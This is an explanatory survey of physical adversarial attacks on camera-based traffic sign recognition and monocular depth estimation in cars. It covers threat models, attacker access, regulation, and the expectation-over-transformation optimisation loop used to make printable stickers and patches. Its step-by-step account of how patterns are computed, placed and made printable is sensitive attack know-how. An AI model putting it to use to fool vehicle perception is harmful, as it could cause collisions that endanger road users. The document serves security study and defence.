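# Physical adversarial attacks on traffic sign recognition and monocular depth estimation in autonomous driving: threat models and real-world evidence

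## How a driving system reads signs and estimates distance

A physical adversarial attack on a driving system changes the scene in front of the car's camera so that the car's software misreads the image. A sticker on a stop sign or a patterned sheet on the back of a van can have this effect. The attacker does not have to break into the car's computers. The tasks that researchers have attacked this way include traffic sign recognition (TSR), which finds traffic signs in the camera image and reads their type, and monocular depth estimation (MDE), which predicts the distance to whatever each pixel shows, using a single camera's image. Both now rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set from examples during training.

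### From camera image to recognised sign

The TSR chain begins with a camera behind the windscreen, which delivers a stream of still images, or frames. An object detector, a neural network that locates and names objects, processes each frame and outputs rectangular boxes, each with a class label, such as "stop", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes that score below a fixed threshold and keeps only the highest-scoring box when several cover the same sign. The threshold matters for security because a stop sign that scores 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5 is missing from every later step, even though the network nearly detected it.

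Detectors come in two families, one-stage and two-stage. A one-stage detector such as YOLO ("you only look once") computes boxes, scores and labels in a single pass over the image. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and corrects its outline. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe one-stage detectors as faster and two-stage detectors as more accurate. An attack pattern tuned to YOLO may fail against Faster R-CNN because the two detectors process images differently.

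Some systems use the detector only to find signs. A separate network, the classifier, then receives the cropped image of each sign and picks its type from a list. Because the classifier only receives signs that have already been located, an experiment on the classifier alone can show that it mistakes one sign for another, but not that a car would overlook the sign.

A driving system rarely relies on a single frame to recognise a sign. At 25 mph (about 11 metres per second), a car covers the last 40 metres before a sign in about 3.6 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records more than a hundred images in that time. Tracking software links the detector's boxes from successive frames to one sign and keeps track of it through frames in which the detector misses it. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, ordinary tracking typically keeps a lost detection for less than three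 seconds. They also found that commercial cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, a design called spatial memorisation.

How a recognised sign is used depends on the car. It may only light up an icon on the dashboard, or a speed limiter can use the number as its maximum speed. In a more automated car, the planner, the software that chooses path and speed, may brake for a stop sign, so the same misreading does far more harm there than in a car that only displays an icon.

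### Distance from one image

Two cameras side by side can triangulate distance, and a lidar measures it with laser pulses, but a single image allows neither method. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) calls the problem ill-posed because scenes of different sizes can produce identical images. In a simple camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with height $h = fH/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 720$, a car 1.5 metres tall and 15 metres away appears 72 pixels tall, as does a toy car 15 centimetres tall and 1.5 metres away.

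A monocular depth network has to rely on regularities in its training images to estimate distance. Some models output metric depth, in metres. Others output relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown positive scale $\alpha$ and sometimes a shift $\beta$, so $D$ and $\alpha D + \beta$ are equally valid answers. Relative depth shows which of two objects is nearer, but braking decisions require distances in metres. Metric depth estimates depend on the camera's focal length, so a model trained on images from only one camera can misjudge distances in images from another.

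van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, investigated which regularities one such network, MonoDepth, had picked up. They started from two formulas that could turn a picture of a car into a distance:

$$Z = \frac{f}{h}H \qquad \text{and} \qquad Z = \frac{f}{y}Y$$

The left method uses the car's apparent size and requires its true height $H$. The right method uses the camera's height $Y$ above the road and the vertical position $y$, measured from the image centre, of the point where the car touches the ground. The right method works for objects of any size, but only on flat ground and with a known camera angle.

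Van Dijk and de Croon separated the effects of size and position in the image by cutting cars out of images from KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, and pasting them into other KITTI scenes as if they stood up to three times as far away. When both size and position changed, the network's distance estimates stayed close to the correct values. When only position changed, the estimates were still usable, but slightly too large and more scattered. When only size changed, the estimates did not change.

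Because the estimate relies on vertical position, it is more sensitive to small errors at long range. For a camera 1.65 metres above the road with $f = 720$, a car at 15 metres touches the ground 79 pixels below the image centre, and a car at 50 metres only 24 pixels below it. A one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 20 centimetres at 15 metres and by more than 2 metres at 50 metres. The camera's tilt also affects the estimate, and MonoDepth corrected for it only partly. When van Dijk and de Croon shifted the horizon by cropping images at different heights, the depth map reflected about 70% of the shift.

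Their other tests suggest that the network relies on edges and shadows to detect objects. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road did not appear in the depth map, which showed flat road in their place. With a dark shadow underneath, both appeared, though the fridge only up to the line between its two doors. A car with its middle erased but its bottom and side edges intact still appeared almost whole. Colour hardly mattered, as greyscale images raised the average relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130, whereas flat colours without any texture raised it to 0.244. Paint and paper can imitate the contrast at an object's edges. However, van Dijk and de Croon acknowledge that they tested only one network trained on one dataset.

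Newer models contain a wider range of cues. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) froze 20 large vision models and trained small networks to read six cues of human depth perception from their internal features: height in the image, shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture gradient. More recent and larger models did better. Depth Anything V2, a general-purpose depth model, ranked first, but no model excelled on all six cues. This test shows that the features contain information about the cues, but not that the depth estimate depends on it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, comes closer to testing that dependence because it also manipulated images to remove or preserve particular cues. It reports three families of depth-related features, which respond to converging lines, soft shadows and abrupt changes of texture.

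Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues argued early on, in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), that MDE is open to attack because it depends too much on features other than depth, such as colour, vertical position and shadows. Colour is the weakest of these examples, given the greyscale result, but their argument does not depend on it.

### Training, inverse depth and pseudo-lidar

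Supervised training compares the network's output with measured depth and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Outdoors, the measurements usually come from lidar and are sparse. In KITTI, only about 5% of the pixels in an image have a depth measurement.

Self-supervised training does not need measured depth. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) describes the version used in Monodepth2, a frequent target of later attacks. The network predicts a depth map for one frame. The training software uses this map and the camera's movement to calculate where each pixel should lie in a neighbouring frame, then rebuilds the first frame from the second frame's pixels. Correct depth gives a good match, so the mismatch between the rebuilt and real frames can serve as the training error. A second network estimates the camera's movement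 in video, while calibration provides the relative position of side-by-side cameras.

The method can fail when a car ahead drives at the same speed as the camera. The car stays in the same place in the image, as an infinitely distant object would, and earlier models sometimes predicted infinite depth where such cars were. To reduce this error, Monodepth2's training leaves out pixels that do not change between frames.

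Many of these networks do not output depth directly. Monodepth2's last layer gives a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, which the software converts with

$$D = \frac{1}{a\sigma + b}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ keep $D$ between 0.1 and 100 units. This is inverse depth: a large output means a near object. The limits imply $a = 9.99$ and $b = 0.01$. If one unit is a metre, an output of 0.009 corresponds to 10 metres, 0.004 to 20 metres and 0.001 to 50 metres. Most of the distances that matter in traffic thus occupy less than a hundredth of the output scale, and a shift of 0.003 turns 20 metres into 50. To make an object seem farther away, an attack has to push the number towards zero.

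A planner needs objects, however, and a depth map contains only pixels. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, bridged the gap by converting the depth map into a cloud of points in space, like the one a lidar would deliver. For a pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ with estimated depth $D(u,v)$, the position of the point is

$$z = D(u,v), \qquad x = \frac{(u - c_U)\,z}{f_U}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_V)\,z}{f_V}$$

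where $(c_U, c_V)$ is the image centre and $f_U$ and $f_V$ are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths. Existing lidar software can then search the cloud for cars and draw a three-dimensional box around each.

Converting a depth map to a point cloud adds no information, but on KITTI it raised the detection accuracy for objects within 30 metres from 22%, the best earlier result from camera images, to 74%. Wang, Chao and colleagues attribute the gain to the form of the data. In a depth map, a distant car is small and its pixels lie right next to those of the background far behind it, while in a point cloud a car has its true size at any distance. Their main results use depth from two cameras. The formulas work equally for MDE, but the team warns that the depth network in its single-camera trial may have been trained on some of the test images.

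Because $z$ appears in the formulas for all three coordinates, an error in depth moves the point along the line of sight. For example, if a tail light is 7 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the left, but the network estimates its depth as 14 metres, the computed point is 1.6 metres to the left. If the error varies across the rear of a car, the points no longer form the shape of a car, and the lidar software may not detect an object there.

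### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write it as the original image $x$ plus a change $\delta$, where the model $f$ gives a different answer for the sum:

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$$

In the classic digital case, $\delta$ changes every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. Nobody can apply such a change to a real street. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern $p$, optimised against a neural network, that changes only one area of the image. In the formula, $\delta = m \odot (p - x)$, where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This replaces the pixels inside the patch with $p$ and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

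An attack on sign recognition succeeds if it makes the system miss a sign, see one that is not there, or read one as another, depending on the attacker's goal. A depth model outputs distance estimates, and almost any change to the image shifts them slightly, so studies of monocular depth estimation (MDE) have to specify how many metres of error count as success.

How an attacker finds $p$ depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel of the pattern affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither the weights nor the architecture. They then often compute the pattern on a surrogate, an accessible model that does a similar job, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Guesmi and colleagues classify transfer attacks separately as "grey-box", while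 Wang, Xie and colleagues call them black-box and consider them the most realistic threat to commercial cars, whose software is closed.

### What cars on the road use

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a common commercial feature. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of camera-based TSR for at least 13. This count does not show how many of the cars sold had TSR.

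In the European Union, Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in new car types since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system determines the speed limit and, if the driver exceeds it, gives an alert or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it. These systems usually get the limit from cameras and digital maps, so a car that also checks the map may still get the correct limit when an attack makes its camera misread a sign.

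The role of MDE in production cars is less certain. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) justify attacking MDE by writing that Tesla has built it into its production Autopilot. They cite two videos, one from a Tesla AI Day. This evidence is at least four years old. For Toyota and Huawei, they cite only research.

According to 钛媒体's *四大工程秘密* ("four engineering secrets"), a Chinese trade-press article of November 2026, Tesla's older system projected camera images into a three-dimensional grid, estimated which cells were occupied, and had separate network branches for lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. From version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, Tesla gradually removed these intermediate results and moved to an end-to-end network, which turns camera video into driving commands. In version 15, a single vision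 encoder condenses the video 18 times per second into lists of numbers that mix depth, outlines and motion. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters turns these lists into steering and acceleration. Tesla has not published the encoder's internal structure.

Tesla's network can still produce readable outputs alongside its driving commands, according to *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese blog's account of a June 2026 talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy. The blog lists occupancy, objects, traffic lights, signs and speed limits among these outputs, but not a separate depth map. Sawyer Merritt adds, in a social-media summary of Tesla's approach, that these outputs are used for debugging and safety checks, not to drive the car. These accounts are second-hand, and some part of the system may compute a depth map even though the blog doesn't list one.

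Other manufacturers also began to replace chains of separate modules with end-to-end networks around 2024 and 2025. This makes attacks on research models weaker evidence about commercial cars. Monodepth2 produces one depth map from one image, whereas Tesla's encoder combines images from several cameras with past frames and passes on features that outsiders cannot inspect. A Tesla still has to infer distance from camera images, so it may share some of the weaknesses of MDE, but an error of several metres in Monodepth2 does not establish how a 2026 Tesla would behave.

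## What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

Whether a misread sign or a wrong distance estimate is a security problem depends on who could cause it and how much that would cost them. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker they have in mind. For a car's camera software, the threat model has to cover what error the attacker wants, what they know about the target network, which objects they can reach, and how expensive and visible the attack is. Success rates from two studies are hard to compare if the attacker had the network's weights in one and only a similar model in the other.

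### Goals

Attacks on TSR are named after the error they cause. Hiding attacks make the system miss a sign, appearing attacks make it detect one that is not there, and misclassification attacks make it read one sign as another. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes causing a particular wrong label $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$, as more challenging than causing any error. The particular label often matters in traffic, because a car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign still slows down, while one that reads it as a 45 mph limit does not.

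An attack on monocular depth estimation can make an object seem farther away, so that the car brakes too late, or nearer, so that it brakes for no reason. It can also hide the object, for instance by giving its pixels the same depth as the background, so that later software finds no obstacle. Random errors are of little use to the attacker. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the goal as moving the estimated distance of one selected object in a chosen direction.

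Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in driving systems. They found that attackers had three driving-related aims: causing a safety hazard, making the car break a traffic rule, and degrading its mobility. To degrade mobility, an attacker might fake an obstacle or a permanent red light, so that a driverless car stands still and blocks the traffic behind it.

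### Knowledge

Shen and colleagues classed 66.7% of the attacks they tallied as white-box, 24.1% as grey-box and 9.3% as black-box. Their grey-box attackers lack the network's weights, but some can see its confidence scores or know detailed sensor parameters. They count attacks transferred from a surrogate model as black-box. Other works define these categories differently, so checking what the attacker in a given study could do is safer than relying on the label.

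An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the target. They submit a pattern, change it slightly and keep the changes that bring the output closer to the goal. This works well against an online service that accepts thousands of images and returns a score for each. A car is much slower to query. When Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars, they started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, so one pass took more than 20 seconds, not counting the time to print and mount the next pattern. The dashboard only shows an icon or no icon, so the attacker can't see how close the attack came to succeeding.

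The realistic attack on commercial TSR is therefore transfer from a surrogate model, without any feedback. Commercial TSR software is closed, and according to Wang and colleagues, nobody has found an effective general way to reverse-engineer it. Transfer attacks succeed less often. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a general paper on the security of AI products, cites experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

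The same paper makes an exception for products that customers can take home. Researchers once reverse-engineered part of the antivirus program Cylance, which the paper says was possible because anyone could obtain a copy. Cars are also on general sale. A buyer who cannot extract the weights can still compute patterns on surrogate models, drive past each one on private land, and use only those that work.

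This puts the buyer between blind transfer and white-box access. If each pattern had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of ten would work with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real patterns are not independent, because a car that resists one may resist similar ones. On one of the four cars that Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented, two of six stop-sign patterns worked every time, while on another all six failed. A pattern that worked in the buyer's tests may also stop working after a software update retrains the network.

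### Access

Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks on the object, the camera and the space between them. Most attackers choose the object. Half of the attacks Shen and colleagues counted changed the surface texture of something in the scene, such as a sign, vehicle, road or piece of clothing.

Traffic signs stand unguarded in public, and an attacker has to reach a sign only once. The road surface is just as accessible. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes an attack by Sato and colleagues, who used printed road patches that looked like dirt to steer a lane-centring system off course. AdvRM, an attack described by He and colleagues, uses a patch disguised as a road marking and can disturb depth estimates.

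An attacker can also use their own vehicle. According to the taxonomy, Guo and colleagues put a patch on the rear of a leading vehicle, which made the car behind fail to detect it or overestimate its distance. They disguised the patch as an advertisement on the back of a truck. A car passes a sign within seconds but may follow a truck for many minutes, which gives the patch more time to work. The drawback for the attacker is that, if the attack causes a crash, the victim's car would hit the attacker's truck.

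Some attackers never touch a sign or a vehicle. They project light onto the scene or into the camera, which requires a clear line of sight and usually nearby equipment. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians instead wear T-shirts with printed patches, stand close together beside the road, and move apart to switch the attack off.

Tampering with the victim's camera requires the closest access to the victim's car. In the scenario described by He and colleagues, the attacker scratches the lens or its cover while the car is parked or in for service. The attacker doesn't need to be there afterward, because headlights or bright reflections trigger the effect. The scratch affects only that car, though it does so wherever the car goes, while a patch in the scene can affect any passing car with vulnerable software.

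### Cost, persistence and visibility

A patch costs little to print, but computing it and making it work outdoors takes effort. Wei and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions. For example, a camera captures a larger pattern with more contrast more reliably, but the pattern also attracts more attention.

How conspicuous an attack can be depends on the setting. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. On a road, the pattern usually needs only to look unsuspicious. This is hard to achieve with patches on signs. *The Outline of Deception*, a 2025 paper on edge patches, points out that strong patches tend to cover the sign's main content,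 and that the attacker must leave them in place for long periods without anyone noticing.

An attack can be made visible only while it is in use. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the attacker paints a sign with ink that is transparent in normal light, then switches on an ultraviolet lamp at the roadside when the victim's car approaches. The car reads a no-parking sign as a stop sign. The attacker can control the timing, but has to install the lamp and keep it powered.

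| Attack family | Usual goal | What the attacker must know | What they touch | Persistence and visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a real sign | Hiding, misclassification | A target or surrogate model | The sign, once | Stay until removal; visible, may pass for graffiti |
| Poster of a whole sign | Appearing, hiding | A target or surrogate model | The roadside or the sign's face | Stays until removal; plainly visible |
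| Fluorescent ink | Misclassification | A target or surrogate model | The sign, plus a lamp nearby | Works only under the lamp; otherwise transparent |
| Patterns on clothing | Appearing | A target or surrogate model | Pedestrians beside the road | Works while the wearers stand together; looks like printed clothing |
| Patch or texture on a vehicle | Farther, vanished | A target or surrogate model | The vehicle's rear or body | Travels with the vehicle; may pass for advertising |
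| Pattern on the road | Wrong depth or steering | A target or surrogate model | The road surface | Stays until wear or cleaning; may pass for dirt or markings |
| Projector or laser | Hiding, appearing, misclassification | Nothing for a plain picture of a sign; a model for a computed pattern | The light reaching the scene or camera | Ends when the device is off; visibility varies |
| Scratch or sticker on the lens | Nearer, farther, hiding | Camera details and a target or surrogate model | One victim's camera, once | Stays on that car; a scratch may pass for wear |

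### Who is harmed

In a car that displays signs but does not act on them, the driver can still see the real sign through the windscreen. A hiding attack harms them only if they rely on the display, for instance because they were looking elsewhere when they passed a 25 mph sign near a school. A false icon may confuse or annoy them.

If a car adjusts its own speed, a fake low limit can make it slow down abruptly in fast traffic, and a fake high one can make it speed. Errors in depth leave even less time to react. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. Suppose its software starts to brake when it estimates that a stationary van is 20 metres away. If an attack adds 10 metres to the estimate, the car starts braking only 10 metres from the van and hits it at about 31 km/h. With this degree of automation, the driver must still watch the road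 and intervene, so the outcome also depends on their attention.

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, so a missed stop sign can lead to a collision at the junction and a false obstacle can strand the car. However, other sensors or a map may reveal the error, and a wrong detection doesn't always affect the car's braking. In several tests in *Dynamic Deception*, the model often detected the false stop sign but the vehicle did not stop. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 attack and defence evaluations had examined the vehicle's behaviour, so much of the harm described in papers at that time was inferred.

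### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone who wants cars to crash at a junction would bother with an adversarial pattern. The attacker could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. None of this requires any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works against every model, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Designers must therefore make driverless cars safe without a visible stop sign anyway, and if they succeed, an attacker gains little by hiding one.

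This argument mainly targeted research on defences against tiny, invisible changes to images, but it also applies to the large stickers used in physical attacks. Three replies are possible.

The first reply is deniability. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. A missing stop sign is conspicuous, whereas *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on road signs are not uncommon and do not prompt immediate removal. This reply holds only for patterns that look like ordinary stickers or dirt, because a poster covered in garish noise is hardly easier to explain than a bag over the sign.

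An adversarial pattern can also affect only automated cars, if people can still read the sign. A bag over a stop sign, by contrast, endangers every driver and will soon draw complaints. Researchers have to test whether a given pattern affects only machines. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people judged images from several appearing attacks. Only 21% took the paper's own attack for a normal sign, but 68% recognised a stop sign in images from an earlier method that contained the word "STOP". The earlier method therefore offers an attacker little advantage over an ordinary fake sign. A human driver who can still read the sign can correct the car, so machine-only attacks are most useful against driverless cars and inattentive drivers.

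Scale is currently the weakest of the replies. Anyone can print a working pattern once it is published, and a patch on a truck can reach many cars in a day. But someone still has to put up each copy, just as with a bag, and a pattern that works on only one model of car does not affect most of the traffic. The argument would be stronger if one pattern worked on many brands, or if many brands used the same network.

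The objection applies only partly to depth estimation. There is no sign to remove, and an attacker has no equally simple way to make a parked van seem farther away while leaving it in plain view of people. An attacker who only wants a collision still has cruder options, such as leaving an obstacle on the road at night.

### Attacks outside research

There is little evidence of malicious use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* examines eight supposedly real or practical attacks on AI systems, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such cases. None concerns road traffic. The paper suggests that the difficulty of white-box attacks explains the "lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild". A second paper from 2023, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reports that Apruzzese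 and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computes the gradients used to make most adversarial patterns.

Guesmi and colleagues write that adversarial attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios", but their example is a printed image that fools classifiers under different lighting rather than a crime. None of these works documents a deliberate adversarial-pattern attack on a public road, but they date from 2023 and do not survey traffic incidents. A successful attack could also go unrecorded, because a missing dashboard icon looks like an ordinary recognition error.

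### Regulation and standards

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires manufacturers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks before they can get approval for a new type of vehicle in countries that apply the regulation. An annex lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider, including forged messages, malware and hardware tampering. The closest entry to a camera attack is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention altered road signs or adversarial patterns.

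Manufacturers cannot ignore such attacks for that reason alone, because the regulation also requires them to assess "any other relevant risk". The manufacturer assesses whether a patterned sign is a relevant risk, and the approval authority reviews that assessment. The measure listed for sensor manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which might help against a scratched lens but not against a sticker on a sign. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help if a map still contained the hidden sign. Manufacturers must also monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, so a documented case could eventually come from those reports.

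ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate. A typical example is a network that fails to detect a faded stop sign. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the same network's failure on a deliberately altered sign falls under security engineering, even though the underlying weakness may be the same. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

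ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs of AI systems. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that such a system is safe. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer could include resistance to adversarial patterns in its safety argument, but would have to look elsewhere for a test specific to one kind of network.

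## How a printed pattern is made to work through a camera

An attacker who alters a digital image can set every pixel exactly, but one who puts a printed pattern on a sign or a van can't fully control the pixels the camera records. The printer changes the pattern's colours, the camera blurs its fine detail, and its size and angle in the image change as the car approaches. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could remain effective despite these changes. Many later attacks on sign recognition and depth estimation use a method that came out of that dispute.

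### Patterns made for a single view

Lu, Sibai and colleagues raised the doubts in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017). They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the images with three standard attack methods, each of which computes a change for one image at a time. They then printed altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which is like seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. For the attack that builds up its change in many small steps, YOLO detected altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but 96% as often at 1.5 metres.

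The test was weak at 1.5 metres because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints there, leaving few for an attack to suppress. One set of patterns, computed against a sign classifier, even worked better from farther away, probably because they were coarser. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one distance and loses its effect at others.

They also attached printed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The altered signs rarely caused an error, although YOLO labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would still recognise the sign.

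Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, conceding that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. But Athalye also optimized new pictures to fool the classifier across many randomly resized, rotated and shifted versions at once, and these kept fooling it under new random changes of the same kinds.

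### Optimising for the average view

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation (EOT). It optimises a pattern for its average effect over many random changes of angle, size, light and colour:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

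Here $x$ is the original image or surface, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range $T$. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label $y^*$ after the transformation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. In the second term, $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. The software cannot average over every possible view, so it draws a few new transformations at each step.

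Averaging over viewing distances can change which pattern an attacker chooses. Suppose a detector gives an unaltered stop sign a confidence of 0.9 at 10, 20 and 30 metres, and discards detections below 0.5. The attacker can fill a sticker with fine lines or coarse blotches. The fine lines lower the confidence by 0.9 at 10 metres, where the camera resolves them, by 0.1 at 20 metres, and not at all at 30 metres. The blotches lower it by 0.5 at every distance, so they have the larger average effect.

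| Sticker | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Fine lines | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Coarse blotches | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

An attacker who optimises only for the view at 10 metres chooses the fine lines, but the detector still finds the sign in the other two views. An attacker who optimises for the mean across all three views chooses the blotches, which hide the sign in each of them.

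EOT ranks stickers by their average result across views, so a sticker can rank well and still fail in one view. Suppose the detector's confidence in the sign is 0.0 and 0.1 in two views and 0.8 at 30 metres. The mean of 0.3 beats the blotches, but the detector still finds the sign at 30 metres. In a car with spatial memorisation, that one detection may be enough to defeat the attack.

On 1,000 digital images, EOT produced the chosen wrong label in an average of 96.4% of random transformations. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. These results are strong evidence that the method works across viewing angles,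 but weaker evidence that it works across distances, because the largest camera distance in the optimisation was only 20% greater than the smallest. By comparison, a sign's size in the image quadruples as a car approaches from 40 to 10 metres away.

### The optimisation loop

Attacks on sign recognition and depth estimation use the same basic loop. The attacker chooses a region with a mask $m$, and software pastes the current pattern $p$ into that region of a photograph of the target object.

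The effect of a patch depends heavily on where it is placed. Cheng and colleagues divided the rear of a car into nine equal regions and optimised a patch for each one. They measured the mean depth error, the average change an attack causes in the target object's estimated depth. With the car 7 metres away, the error in Monodepth2's estimates ranged from 3.23 to 14.95 metres, depending on the region. When the software also optimised the position of a patch of the same size, the error reached 16.84 metres.

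To optimise the patch's position, the software has to calculate how the result would change if an edge moved slightly. This is impossible with a sharp-edged mask, whose values jump from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave their rectangular mask gradual edges. It starts at full size and shrinks until it covers a preset share of the object. They rejected optimising each mask pixel separately because this produces scattered specks that are hard to print and stick on. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) also varies the patch's outline.

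In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used two steps to fit their masks and patterns to stop signs. They first computed a pattern that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, which concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive. Then they drew a mask over those areas, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and recomputed the pattern inside it. They called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2.

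Next, the software changes the object's size, angle and brightness at random and pastes it into a random street scene. To keep the scene physically plausible, Cheng and colleagues calculate the object's vertical position from its size, so that a smaller car sits higher in the image, as a more distant one would. Depth networks rely heavily on vertical position, so a pattern optimised on cars floating above the road might not work on real cars. For flat patches, *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) uses random rotation and scaling, and Yamanaka and colleagues add perspective, which makes the far side of a tilted sheet look smaller.

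Eykholt and colleagues supplemented such synthetic changes with photographs of a real sign from various distances and angles and in different light, because they expected simulation alone to miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that this requires many photographs of every new object and does not extend easily to three-dimensional shapes.

The software then runs the target network on the finished scene and computes the loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the attacker's goal. If the attack is meant to hide a stop sign, the loss can be the highest stop-sign confidence in any box. If it is meant to make a car seem farther away, the loss can be based on the car's inverse depth. The software next calculates the gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel of the pattern would lower the loss. It adjusts each pixel slightly to lower the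 loss and starts again with new scenes. This resembles ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pattern changes. An attacker without the target's weights runs the loop on a surrogate network.

Cheng and colleagues tested patches on a car placed 7 to 35 metres away in digital scenes and found that the random transformations used in EOT increased the patches' effect by 40.63%.

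### Making the pattern printable

The loop so far would happily produce colours that no printer can reproduce and details that no camera can resolve. Attackers therefore add further terms to the loss. In a common notation, the whole problem is

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(p)\big] + \lambda_1\, TV(p) + \lambda_2\, NPS(p) + \lambda_3\, S(p)$$

where $J$ is the attack loss in one random scene, $TV$ penalises roughness, $NPS$ penalises unprintable colours, and $S$ penalises a conspicuous appearance. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$ set how much each term counts. Each term rules out some patterns that would have fooled the network, so a heavier weight usually means a weaker attack. Few attacks need every term. RP2, for example, penalises unprintable colours and the size of the change but has no separate term for roughness.

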